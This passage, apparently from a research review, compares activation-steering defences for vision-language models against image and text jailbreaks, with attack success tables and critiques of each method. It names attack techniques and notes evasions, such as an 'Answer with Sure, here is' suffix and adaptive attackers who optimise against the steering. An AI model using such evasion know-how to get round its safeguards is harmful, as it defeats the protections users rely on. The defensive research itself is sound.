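At some intermediate value of r, the model switches from complying to refusing. Its token scores are roughly a linear function of the last-layer activation, so if a compliant opening leads by 6 points in the original activation and a refusal leads by 10 in μₙ, refusal takes over when 10r exceeds 6(1 − r), which happens above r = 0.375. Park and colleagues' tests with a fixed r are consistent with this. Setting r to 0.25 for every input barely improved safety, while 0.5 and 0.75 greatly reduced successful attacks but severely damaged ordinary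 answers.

The tests of RAS covered five open-weight models and used the classifier MD-Judge as the judge. SPA-VL supplied 265 harmful questions about images, and FigStep supplied 500 images of a printed list with a harmful title. The MM-SafetyBench images combined a generated scene with printed words, and JOOD blended harmful images with harmless ones. The perturbation attacks used 200 prompts, and their results are averaged over three values of ε and an unconstrained attack. The table gives attack success rates (%) without and with RAS, and the MM-Vet scores.

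| Model | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JOOD | Perturbation | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 → 7.6 | 59.3 → 2.8 | 40.1 → 2.6 | 51.6 → 6.4 | 43.1 → 14.3 | 30.5 → 30.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8 → 3.4 | 61.6 → 0.4 | 41.0 → 2.2 | 48.7 → 7.3 | 34.5 → 4.5 | 35.6 → 35.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.1 → 1.2 | 22.0 → 3.4 | 26.1 → 0.6 | 16.7 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 1.4 | 52.8 → 50.8 |
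| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12.5 → 2.5 | 52.4 → 0.6 | 33.1 → 0.4 | 9.6 → 0.4 | 20.3 → 2.9 | 48.7 → 46.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 27.6 → 4.9 | 22.6 → 7.2 | 21.8 → 5.9 | 19.3 → 2.7 | 16.1 → 1.0 | 50.1 → 49.8 |

These are large reductions on varied attacks, but steering contributes little to them. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the reformulated question without steering, the success rates were 7.1% on SPA-VL, 2.8% on FigStep and 3.5% on MM-SafetyBench, almost the same as with full RAS. Steering did raise the MM-Vet score, from 28.6 to 30.5. The protection therefore comes from the safety instruction and the description, as it came from the safety prefix in SafeSteer, and the gate lets the model answer harmless questions in their original form. A simple switch that refused when r was high would probably work nearly as well.

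The gate is also sensitive to instructions about how the model should begin its answer. Adding "Answer with 'Sure, here is'" to the MM-SafetyBench prompts raised the attack success rate against RAS on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2.6% to 28.9%, probably because the suffix changes the first few trial tokens, the only ones the gate examines. Without a defence, the rate rose only from 40.1% to 44.2%. RAS still had the lowest rate of the eight configurations in that test.

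RAS caused few false refusals. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, another set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Setting up RAS took 1.35 minutes on an H200 GPU. ASTRA took 472 minutes on the same machine, 469 of which were spent making the adversarial images. RAS needs more computation per query, because the model has to write a description (about 22 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B) and process the reformulated question before answering.

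### AutoSteer: a classifier that switches on a refusal matrix

AutoSteer replaces the steering vector with a matrix. In *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lyucheng Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the matrix, W, on 3,000 harmful entries from VLSafe, with a stock refusal as the target. VLSafe's images are harmless, but for LLaVA-OneVision the team also added 3,000 toxic images from another dataset, ToViLaG.

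A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last activation, h, by a vector for that token, e. AutoSteer changes the token vectors to (I + λW)·e, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength. The new score is

h·(I + λW)e = (h + λWᵀh)·e

so the change is equivalent to shifting the activation by λWᵀh. The shift depends on the input even before any gate comes in, and like NullSteer's it is a linear function of the activation.

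The gate is a small neural network that reads the activation a at one layer and outputs a probability p that the input is toxic. With the usual threshold, the rule is

g = 1 if p(a) > 0.5, otherwise 0

h' = h + g·λ·Wᵀh

To choose the layer, Lyucheng Wu and colleagues took pairs of closely matched toxic and safe sentences and subtracted the activations within each pair. They computed the average cosine similarity between these differences. A high average means that the change from safe to toxic has a consistent direction at that layer. The best layers were 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 24 in Chameleon-7B. Wu and colleagues trained the network on the VLSafe questions and 3,000 safe examples constructed to match them.

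A graded gate would probably have behaved much the same, because p was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The models also responded abruptly to the steering strength λ. On LLaVA-OneVision, most of the fall in attack success came as λ rose from 0 to about 0.05. In one example, a model was asked how to hurt people with a skateboard. Its answer drifted to cycling at intermediate strength, and it refused only when the steering was stronger.

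The main test compared AutoSteer with a version that applies its matrix to every input. Each test set had 500 entries. The three ToViLaG+ sets have toxic content in the text, the image or both. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model and test | No defence | Always on | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, VLSafe | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, toxic text | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
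| LLaVA-OneVision, toxic image | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, both | 30.0 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Chameleon, VLSafe | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Chameleon, toxic text | 51.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| Chameleon, toxic image | 52.0 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| Chameleon, both | 56.1 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The gap between the last two columns is roughly the effect of attacks that the gate misses. It is largest for toxic images on Chameleon, where a classifier failed to recognise this kind of input at any layer. These tests show little benefit from the gate. On LLaVA-OneVision, leaving the matrix on lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 60.8% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 48.4% to 47.8% on the exam questions of MMMU. AutoSteer restored both scores, a gain of about five answers in 500 on RealWorldQA and three in 500 on MMMU.

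Park and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B were much less favourable. AutoSteer reduced the attack success rate on SPA-VL from 47.2% to 8.3%, but on FigStep only from 59.3% to 55.0%, and the model's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose from 4.0% to 62.4%. A classifier that had mainly learned alarming wording would make both errors, because FigStep's text lacks such wording and many safe XSTest prompts contain it. Park and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, on a model for which AutoSteer's developers had not tuned it. On LLaVA-OneVision, for which the developers had tuned it, AutoSteer cut FigStep's success rate from 22.0% to 2.3% but lowered the MM-Vet score from 52.8 to 47.5.

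### L2S: a steering vector for each input, but no gate

The safe reply to a request for help with a burglary is a refusal, but a question about a medical symptom may only need advice to see a doctor. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) argue that one fixed vector cannot produce both kinds of reply.

They make a vector for each training input by appending two contrasting replies, one that treats the request in the desired way and one that does not. They subtract the resulting activations at layer 15:

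z = h(input + desired reply) − h(input + undesired reply)

For nine categories of harmful activity, the replies treat the request as harmful or as safe. For legal, financial and health questions, they refer the user to a human expert or treat the question as suitable for an AI. Someone has to know the category to choose the right pair, which is impossible when a new request arrives. L2S therefore trains a small network, f, to predict z from c, the activation of the query's last token at layer 30. It minimises the average of

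‖z − f(c)‖²

and then applies the prediction to every token that the model generates:

h' = h + α·f(c)

The prediction that minimises this loss is the average of z over inputs with the same c. If c does not show whether a request is criminal or medical, f returns a blend of the vectors for the two kinds of request.

L2S conditions on the input only through the predicted vector, because the multiplier α is constant. Its safety training used only MM-SafetyBench queries and no ordinary questions, so the network was never trained to return a vector near zero for harmless inputs. Adding such inputs to the training set with a target of z = 0 would be a simple way to gate the steering.

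Parekh and colleagues tested L2S on LLaVA-v1.5 with 1,531 MM-SafetyBench queries, using the images that combine a scene with printed words. They trained on 80% of the queries and tested on the rest, about 306, so both sets contain structured attacks from the same benchmark. Llama-Guard-3-8B estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of replies whose probability exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. Gemini-2.0-Flash rated reply quality from 0 to 9. For each method, Parekh and colleagues chose the α that worked best without lowering quality by more than 10%.

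| Method | Unsafe score (%) | Refers user to an expert (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.6 | 25.0 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 18.3 | 22.4 | 6.36 |
| Average of all z | 16.1 | 32.9 | 6.61 |
| Average of z, harmful-activity replies only | 8.9 | 27.6 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 8.2 | 39.5 | 6.56 |
| Correct pair of replies known in advance | 9.4 | 38.2 | 6.49 |

L2S is no better than a well-chosen fixed vector at preventing harmful replies, since the gap between 8.2% and 8.9% is about two replies. L2S also does slightly better than the vectors it learned to imitate, which suggests that differences of this size are noise. L2S is better at referring users to experts. The percentages fit a set of 76 questions, with L2S referring users on 30 and the average of all z on 25. This somewhat supports varying the direction, but the sample is small.

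Parekh and colleagues scaled the random direction to the same length as z, which provides a control that ASTRA's experiments lacked. The random direction lowered the unsafe score by 9.3 points, nearly half of L2S's reduction. Some of the benefit of steering may therefore come from disturbing the model, although the random direction also reduced quality the most and did not increase referrals to experts.

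Varying the direction helped more clearly in a separate test that asked whether an object appears in a picture. On randomly chosen objects, the average vector lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 83.5%, while L2S raised it to 87.7%. The desired answer varies from question to question, so averaging the vectors removes much of the useful information.

### SPO-VLM: one vector refined by reinforcement learning

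SPO-VLM, which Sihao Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ACML in December 2025, is the source of the less favourable results for ASTRA on LLaVA-v1.5. Its first stage computes a mean difference on each of RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench and the Anthropic red-teaming prompts, then combines them with fixed weights:

v = 0.5·v₁ + 0.4·v₂ + 0.4·v₃

The second stage starts from this vector and improves it with a variant of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely while limiting the size of each update. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each training question there is a desired reply, r_T, and an undesired one, r_O, and the algorithm tracks

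ratio = P(r_T | h + v)/P(r_T | h) − P(r_O | h + v)/P(r_O | h)

which grows when v favours the desired reply. The reward has two parts:

R = 2·(exp(−β·toxicity) − 0.5) − cos(image, caption)

The first part of the reward is 1 for a reply with no toxicity and, if β is large, approaches −1 as toxicity rises. The second part compares the average activations of the image and its caption, and is meant to preserve visual understanding. As printed, it has the wrong sign for this, because the reward falls as the two averages become more alike.

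The ratio also fits PPO poorly. In standard PPO, the ratio starts at 1 and the algorithm limits how far it moves from 1. Here both fractions equal 1 when v is zero, so the ratio, which is their difference, is 0. Near that point, the printed objective has a gradient only for rewards above expectation, so the vector can't learn from rewards below it. The code may differ from the formulas on both points.

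At test time the update is simply

h' = h + v*

where v* is the learned vector. The word "adaptive" in the paper refers to how the vector combines several datasets. The experiments list the same values of α as ASTRA's, 7 and 10, which may mean that they also used ASTRA's gate, but the method section describes none.

Sihao Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on SPO-VLM as on ASTRA, using all three models. SPO-VLM reduced the attack success rate from 19.19–75.00% to 4.39–6.38% on AdvBench, and from 55.17–74.00% to 3.21–12.18% on the Anthropic prompts. ASTRA's AdvBench rates were only 1.2 to 1.4 points higher. Wu and colleagues do not specify how the images for these prompts were made, but they were probably not ordinary photographs, since Qwen2-VL gave no harmful answers with ordinary photographs in Wang and colleagues' test.

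SPO-VLM's largest reported advantage over ASTRA is in toxicity on LLaVA-v1.5, where it scored 50.37% and ASTRA scored 81.44%. This model accounts for about 90% of the average improvement in toxicity across the three models. However, in Wang and colleagues' own tests, ASTRA scored well below 50.37% on LLaVA-v1.5.

The toxicity results are also biased because Detoxify supplies both the training reward and the test score, so the second stage may partly be fitting to that classifier. On Qwen2-VL, the first stage alone reduced AdvBench successes from 75.00% to 10.96%, and the second stage reduced them to 6.38%. The toxicity score fell from 30.65% to 20.97% after the first stage and to 11.54% after the second. Reinforcement learning therefore adds most on the measure it optimises. The vectors also come from the same three datasets as the main safety tests.

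Results on ordinary tasks vary across models, as one would expect from a fixed vector. MM-Vet scores changed little on Qwen2-VL (49.13 to 49.80) and MiniGPT-4 (32.58 to 31.11), but fell from 28.60 to 20.19 on LLaVA-v1.5.

### A later gate that rotates the activation

CAM-Steer, a method for text-only models from September 2026, adds a different kind of gate. As *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) points out, one prompt can involve several kinds of harm, and steering against one may leave another untouched. CAM-Steer compares the activation with typical safe and unsafe activations for each category of harm to estimate a risk for each. The risks determine how it combines the categories' safety directions, and also an angle θ through which it rotates the activation. A rotation of this kind has the general form

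h' = cos θ·h + sin θ·‖h‖·u

where u is the unit vector perpendicular to h in the plane that h forms with the combined direction. The length of h stays the same, so a high risk cannot produce the very long activations that an additive shift can. Whether this helps against image jailbreaks remains to be tested.

### The designs compared

The table lists the seven vision-language systems and CAM-Steer. Extra passes are those needed for each query, beyond generating the answer itself.

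| System | Source of the direction | Gate | Training | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 16 PGD images | Calibrated cosine, cut off at zero | None, but needs PGD images | None |
| SafeSteer | Effect of a safety prefix on the current input | Classifier risk, positive or negative | Classifier | One, with and without the prefix |
| NullSteer | Refusal targets and PGD images | Component outside the harmless sample | Least-squares fit | None |
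| RAS | Refusals of 50 harmful text questions | Similarity of a trial reply to a refusal | None, but needs 100 calibration examples | Image description and three trial tokens |
| AutoSteer | Harmful questions with images; toxic images for one model | On if classifier risk exceeds 0.5 | Classifier and matrix | None |
| L2S | Contrasting replies to structured attacks | None; the vector varies | Small network | None |
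| SPO-VLM | Three sets of harmful or toxic prompts | None described | Reinforcement learning of one vector | None |
| CAM-Steer (text only) | Safety directions for several harm categories | Risk per category sets direction and angle | Needs safe and unsafe examples | Negligible overhead reported |

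## Unseen image attacks: what transfers

A defender can build a steering vector only from attacks that already exist, so the vector's value depends largely on how well it works against new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that ASTRA should do well because jailbreaks start in different ways but eventually push the model's activations along a common direction that represents harmfulness. A vector along that direction would counter an attack however the attacker triggers the harmful answer.

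They offer this only as a possible explanation of their results, but it makes predictions. Suppose attack k moves the activation by

Δₖ = cₖ·u + sₖ

where u is the common harmful direction, cₖ is the distance moved along it, and sₖ is whatever is peculiar to the attack, such as the texture of optimised pixels. The hypothesis implies that cₖ is large for every successful attack. A vector built from PGD images would then consist mostly of u and should reduce the success of other attacks by a similar proportion. If it consisted mostly of the part peculiar to PGD, it should work on PGD images and fail elsewhere.

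The hypothesis also implies that vectors from different attacks point in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues don't report the cosines between their vectors, which would test this, so the evidence has to come from attack success rates. These are an imperfect test because they depend on the gate as well as the direction. A large sₖ lowers the cosine that controls ASTRA's steering, so an attack can succeed even if it moves the activation along u. Strong steering can also stop an attack merely by disrupting the answer.

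### Perturbation size

A PGD image with a different ε is the mildest kind of unseen attack. Wang and colleagues tested each vector on images of every strength, all from the same ImageNet classes. The vectors built from bounded images worked across strengths, as did the average of all four vectors. The vector built from unconstrained images worked less well on bounded ones.

The source images matter if they make the vector a worse estimate of u. An unconstrained attack can change the whole picture, so its vector may contain more of s. For example, let u and s be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that a bounded attack moves the activation only along u, while the unconstrained images give v = u + 2s. The cosine between the attack and v is 1/√5 = 0.45, so ASTRA's gate sets steering to 45% of the strength it would have with a pure vector. Only 45% of that shift lies along u, which leaves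 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the intended correction.

Zhu and colleagues report a result for NullSteer that fits this account. Jailbreak attacks at ε = 64/255 succeeded slightly less often against a map built at 16/255 than against maps built at 64/255. A tight limit may give a cleaner direction because the attack has to use its small perturbation for changes that produce compliance. But the difference is only a few answers in 110.

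### New pictures and other optimisers

For their main transfer test, Wang and colleagues used the vector from jailbreak images at ε = 16/255 and kept the α they had chosen for known attacks. For the perturbation attacks, they took 12 pictures unlike the ImageNet photographs and optimised them on 55 requests from JailbreakBench. Besides PGD, they used Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum so that each step partly follows the previous ones.

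The table gives attack success rates in per cent without a defence, with ASTRA and with NullSteer, which Zhu and colleagues tested using the same design. The HarmBench classifier classified the answers. GCG is a text-only attack.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 70.91 / 5.45 / 3.28 | 74.55 / 21.82 / 19.95 | 69.09 / 1.82 / 1.74 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 78.18 / 12.73 / 9.43 | 80.00 / 14.55 / 13.86 | 74.55 / 1.82 / 1.70 |
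| Auto-PGD, 16/255 | 74.55 / 5.45 / 4.65 | 76.37 / 15.76 / 14.28 | 80.60 / 1.21 / 1.00 |
| Auto-PGD, 32/255 | 76.36 / 10.91 / 9.42 | 77.57 / 15.76 / 14.35 | 90.30 / 0.61 / 0.61 |
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 78.18 / 16.37 / 14.21 | 80.00 / 18.18 / 16.83 | 87.28 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MI-FGSM, 32/255 | 79.09 / 13.64 / 12.71 | 78.18 / 18.18 / 17.28 | 89.09 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Generated scene | 13.75 / 3.75 / 2.35 | 20.00 / 11.25 / 9.86 | 18.75 / 8.75 / 7.65 |
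| Printed words | 43.75 / 11.25 / 11.57 | 38.75 / 33.75 / 32.53 | 22.50 / 6.25 / 5.80 |
| Scene and words | 43.25 / 8.75 / 6.28 | 61.25 / 40.00 / 38.50 | 55.00 / 25.00 / 24.00 |
| GCG (text only) | 58.18 / 9.09 / 8.24 | 81.82 / 30.91 / 28.58 | 92.73 / 14.55 / 13.50 |

ASTRA cuts the success rate of every perturbation attack by at least 70%. It stops almost all of these attacks on LLaVA-v1.5, where the success rate of PGD at ε = 16/255 falls from 69.09% to 1.82%, or one answer in 55. The vector therefore does not depend on the photographs it came from. Without the defence, the attacks succeed more often than in the test on known attacks, probably because the attacker optimised the images on the same 55 requests that Wang and colleagues then used for testing.

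On Qwen2-VL, PGD images at the same ε succeed 21.82% of the time when the pictures and requests are new, compared with 6.06% in the test on known attacks. The difference, 12 of 55 answers against about 7 of 110, is more than chance would readily explain. Switching the optimiser to Auto-PGD or MI-FGSM as well does not raise the success rate further. This is unsurprising, because all three optimisers follow the gradient of the same model towards the same compliant replies.

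### Structured attacks

For the structured attacks, Wang and colleagues drew 10 items from each of eight MM-SafetyBench categories, including malware, fraud and privacy violation. This gave 80 items for each type of image, so each answer counts for 1.25 percentage points.

These attacks are a more direct test of the hypothesis because they contain no optimised pixels. Over the three types together, ASTRA reduces the number of harmful answers by about 76% on MiniGPT-4 and 58% on LLaVA-v1.5, whereas a vector that captured only the effects of PGD should have almost no effect on them.

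On Qwen2-VL the reduction is only 29%. The rate of harmful answers to attacks with printed words falls from 38.75% to 33.75%, or from 31 answers to 27, which could easily be chance. For attacks that combine a scene with words, the rate falls from 61.25% to 40.00%. That reduction is probably real, but two in five requests still get a harmful answer. On the same model, ASTRA stops most of the perturbation attacks.

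With structured attacks, steering raises the perplexity of the answers by 64% on MiniGPT-4 (from 2.62 to 4.29), by 21% on LLaVA-v1.5 (3.82 to 4.61) and by only 3% on Qwen2-VL (30.00 to 30.92). Protection falls in the same order. The gate may therefore hardly open on Qwen2-VL, because the printed request moves the activation too little along a vector derived from PGD images. Three models are too few to establish this, and perplexity can change for other reasons. Wang and colleagues could settle this by reporting the calibrated cosines for each kind of attack.

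NullSteer has the same weakness. On Qwen2-VL, attack success rates are 32.53% for printed words and 38.50% for the combination, barely below ASTRA's. NullSteer derives its gate and map differently, but both methods learn about harm from PGD images, and this shared training material is a likely cause.

NullSteer's rate is lower than ASTRA's in 26 of the 30 comparisons, equal in three and higher only for printed words on MiniGPT-4. No gap exceeds about two answers. The ASTRA figures again come from the original paper, including an undefended rate of 43.25%, which no whole number of answers out of 80 can produce. Zhu and colleagues' text swaps the two methods' figures for GCG on MiniGPT-4, but the difference is less than one answer either way. They conclude that their directions represent harmful behaviour in general, although on Qwen2-VL NullSteer fails where ASTRA fails. *SteerProbe* (Zhang,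 Hu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested NullSteer on Qwen2-VL-7B and found that its low rate of harmful answers on benchmark inputs did not persist when the same requests took other forms.

### Text-only attacks

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimises the string until the model complies. ASTRA cuts its success by 84% on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.5 and by 62% on Qwen2-VL, in each case more than it cuts the success of the structured attacks as a whole. This is surprising because a purely textual attack should be the hardest case for a vector built from images.

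This supports the idea that images and text share a direction, but the direction need not represent harm. PGD and GCG both search for an input that makes a compliant reply probable, and ASTRA selects visual tokens by how much they raise the probability of an answer that begins with "Sure". The vector may therefore partly represent forced agreement. A structured attack instead presents the request in a form that the model fails to refuse, so it may move the activation less in that direction.

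On this reading, the main difference between attacks is whether they are optimised. That would help explain why the vector from hand-written textual jailbreak templates did nothing against PGD images on Qwen2-VL, while a vector from PGD images works well against optimised text. One could test this directly by optimising images until the model begins its answers to harmless requests with "Sure", then comparing the resulting vector with ASTRA's. If the two were nearly parallel, ASTRA's vector would have little to do with harm.

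### SafeSteer on eight forms of attack

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, using the 40 requests from their ablation in the same eight forms. FigStep and query-relevant images are structured attacks. HADES also moves harmful content into the image, and SI-Attack shuffles the input. VAJM uses an optimised image, while BAP and UMK attack through the image and text together.

The table gives the number of answers out of 40 that GPT-4o judged harmful, with no defence, with ASTRA and with SafeSteer. One answer equals 2.5 percentage points. All three models are the 7-billion-parameter versions.

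| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| FigStep | 39 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 20 / 4 | 12 / 4 / 2 |
| Query-relevant image | 37 / 7 / 1 | 7 / 7 / 2 | 10 / 6 / 4 |
| HADES | 23 / 12 / 3 | 4 / 4 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 2 |
| SI-Attack | 13 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 13 / 2 |
| VAJM | 20 / 1 / 5 | 2 / 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| BAP | 16 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
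| UMK | 35 / 0 / 4 | 39 / 37 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 1 |
| Published average (%) | 62.8 / 9.7 / 5.9 | 25.6 / 22.5 / 1.8 | 24.4 / 9.1 / 3.7 |

SafeSteer has the lowest average on every model, and no attack succeeds against it more than five times in 40. Two of the eight forms of attack, FigStep and query-relevant images, may not be new to its classifier, because they also appear in the benchmark that supplied its training data.

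The overlap does not seem to explain SafeSteer's success. Across the three models, 15 of 240 FigStep and query-relevant image attacks (6.3%) get through SafeSteer, compared with 19 of 600 (3.2%) for the other five attacks. SafeSteer reduces the number of successful attacks by about 88% in the first group and 91% in the second, relative to the undefended models. The classifier therefore appears to detect forms of attack that its training benchmark doesn't contain.

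However, all the requests concern illegal activity, so the classifier may rely on familiar topics when the form of the attack is new. The table is good evidence that SafeSteer as a whole handles many kinds of attack, but weak evidence for a universal harmful direction in the safety subspace, because the safety prefix is active here too.

Zeng and colleagues also treat the small standard deviation across attacks as proof of generalisation. On LLaVA-v1.5 it falls from 24.1 points to 3.9, but rates close to zero cannot vary much, and the standard deviation rises from 38% to 66% of the average rate. The highest rate for any single attack is more useful to a defender, since an attacker can choose the attack. On LLaVA-v1.5 that rate is 12.5% for SafeSteer and 30% for ASTRA.

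On LLaVA-v1.5, each defence does best against attacks like those it learned from. VAJM, BAP and UMK succeed twice in 120 attempts against ASTRA and 10 times against SafeSteer. FigStep, query-relevant images and HADES succeed 21 times against ASTRA and six times against SafeSteer. How the two defences compare on average therefore depends partly on the mix of attacks.

### The re-test of ASTRA

The same table contains the most varied test of ASTRA by another group. The results on LLaVA-v1.5 largely confirm the original ones. The average attack success rate falls from 62.8% to 9.7%, and the number of successes for FigStep, which involves no optimisation, falls from 39 to two. The FigStep result is evidence against a sharp division between optimised and unoptimised attacks, at least on this model.

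On MiniGPT-4, ASTRA does almost nothing. The published average rates of harmful answers are 25.6% without it and 22.5% with it. Even this small reduction is doubtful, because the eight undefended rates in the table average 23.8%. Using that average, ASTRA prevents four of 76 harmful answers. In Wang and colleagues' test, it had reduced the success rate of every attack on MiniGPT-4 by more than 70%.

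Both models are called MiniGPT-4, but Wang and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version, and Zeng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2. The smaller model refuses so reliably that four of the eight attack forms succeed at most twice without a defence, which leaves little to improve. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FigStep and UMK succeed 60 times in 80 attempts on the undefended model and 57 times with ASTRA.

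A second explanation is that ASTRA ran with a coefficient tuned for a different model. The best α varied from 5 to 15 in the original tests, so a setting carried over from another model could well be wrong. But if α had only been too small, ordinary answers should have been unaffected, and the MM-Vet score on MiniGPT-4 dropped from 23.3 to 19.7, with its mathematics component falling from 14.6 to zero. In Wang and colleagues' test, the overall score had risen slightly. The steering was evidently strong enough to alter ordinary answers but did not affect the attacks, which suggests that the vector, the layer or the calibration activation was unsuitable for this model.

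The vector may be the problem, because ASTRA needs successful adversarial images to build it. VAJM images worked twice in 40 attempts on this MiniGPT-4. If the images used to build the vector were as ineffective, the attribution step would have had little compliance to trace. But VAJM was just as weak on Qwen2.5-VL, where ASTRA reduced UMK from 40 successes to none, so weak images can't be the whole explanation.

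Qwen2.5-VL is also the only model on which ASTRA seems to make an attack clearly more successful. SI-Attack rises from seven successes in 40 requests (17.5%) to 13 (32.5%), but the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance. The average on this model is also less reassuring than it looks, because UMK accounts for 40 of the 78 successes without a defence. Across the other attacks, ASTRA only reduces the total from 38 to 29.

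In Zeng and colleagues' larger test, on 450 structured attacks, ASTRA reduced the success rate from 57.3% to 13.3% on LLaVA-v1.5, but only from 22.9% to 20.0% on MiniGPT-4. The difference between the models is therefore not peculiar to the 40 requests in the smaller test. The same group ran both tests, so a poor implementation on MiniGPT-4 could still explain it.

A more recent re-test is more favourable to ASTRA. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA on two newer models as a baseline for their own defence, CARE, with a HarmBench classifier as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without and with ASTRA.

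| Attack | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K | 45.71 → 11.98 | 20.00 → 12.30 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 36.48 → 15.37 | 36.29 → 15.57 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 62.98 → 20.55 | 69.65 → 7.13 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 63.73 → 19.30 | 70.71 → 6.58 |
| PGD, 64/255 | 65.15 → 14.85 | 73.18 → 16.67 |
| PGD, unconstrained | 67.37 → 16.12 | 75.13 → 14.37 |

ASTRA works on both models and more than halves the success rate of structured attacks. It reduces the success rate of PGD attacks by a larger proportion, as it did in the original tests on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-v1.5. These results are useful support because they come from a group with a competing method, which has little incentive to exaggerate ASTRA's performance.

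Some of the figures may be unreliable. In the paper's ablation, LLaVA-OneVision's attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K without a defence is 22.03%, less than half the 45.71% in the main comparison. With the lower baseline, ASTRA's reduction would be about 46% instead of 74%. The four PGD results on Qwen2.5-VL are also within 1.6 points of Wang and colleagues' results on Qwen2-VL, which is surprisingly close for two different models.

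Together, the re-tests make it unlikely that ASTRA's transfer depends on favourable conditions in its developers' laboratory. The MiniGPT-4 result shows that the construction can fail on a particular model, but it doesn't show a general limit, since ASTRA transfers on other models. A defender would notice such a failure only by testing the construction on several attacks.

### One direction or several

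CARE's ablation bears on the hypothesis more directly, because it separates directions found in visual tokens from those found in text tokens. For each token type, Fu and colleagues find the directions in which activations from malicious inputs vary most relative to those from harmless inputs. CARE then removes the components along both sets of directions in the model's middle layers.

If all attacks converged on a single harmful direction, both sets should contain it, and dropping either set should make little difference. The table shows attack success rates (%) on Qwen2.5-VL.

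| Defence | JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | PGD toxicity, 64/255 | PGD jailbreak, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Random directions | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
| Text directions only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Visual directions only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| Both | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

The text directions do better on JailBreakV-28K, which consists mostly of textual jailbreaks. The visual directions do better on structured images and far better on PGD images that elicit toxic text. The two do about equally well on PGD jailbreaks. The same pattern holds for LLaVA-OneVision, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

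These results do not support the strong form of the hypothesis. Each set of directions gives some protection against every attack, whereas random directions do not, so different attacks probably have something in common. But the common part is too small for one set to replace both. In the earlier formula, cₖ is above zero for all of these attacks, while sₖ remains large and differs between text and images.

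ASTRA and CARE act at a similar depth. ASTRA steers Qwen2-VL at layer 14, and Fu and colleagues found that layers 10 to 18 worked best for CARE on Qwen2.5-VL. This weakens the argument that the hypothesis still holds because attacks converge only in later layers, although Wang and colleagues do say that different attacks lead to the harmful direction "eventually". However, CARE changes the output of one component within each layer, whereas ASTRA changes the layer's whole activation. Two imperfect estimates of the same direction could also complement each other, so both sets could be useful even if a single direction existed.

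In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the text-based defence SCANS failed completely against one of the eight attack forms, UMK. On Qwen2.5-VL, UMK succeeded in all 40 attempts against SCANS, while the other seven forms succeeded in only two of 280. ASTRA, whose vector comes from adversarial images, stopped all 40 UMK attempts, but SCANS did better on FigStep and SI-Attack.

An obvious next experiment would reverse ASTRA's transfer test by building the vector from structured images and applying it to PGD images. If the common direction dominated, this vector should work about as well on PGD images as ASTRA's does on structured ones. A further experiment could combine vectors from both kinds of attack. A clear target would be Qwen2-VL, where attacks that use printed words still succeed about a third of the time.

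## Attackers who know the defence

In the transfer tests, the attackers prepared their images on undefended models. PGD on such a model finds an image that makes it comply, even if the image also triggers strong steering in ASTRA. An attacker who knows how ASTRA works can take the steering into account. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested their systems against such an attacker. Against these attackers' jailbreaks, ASTRA kept most of its effect on MiniGPT-4, about half on LLaVA-v1.5 and very little on Qwen2-VL.

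### What an adaptive test has to show

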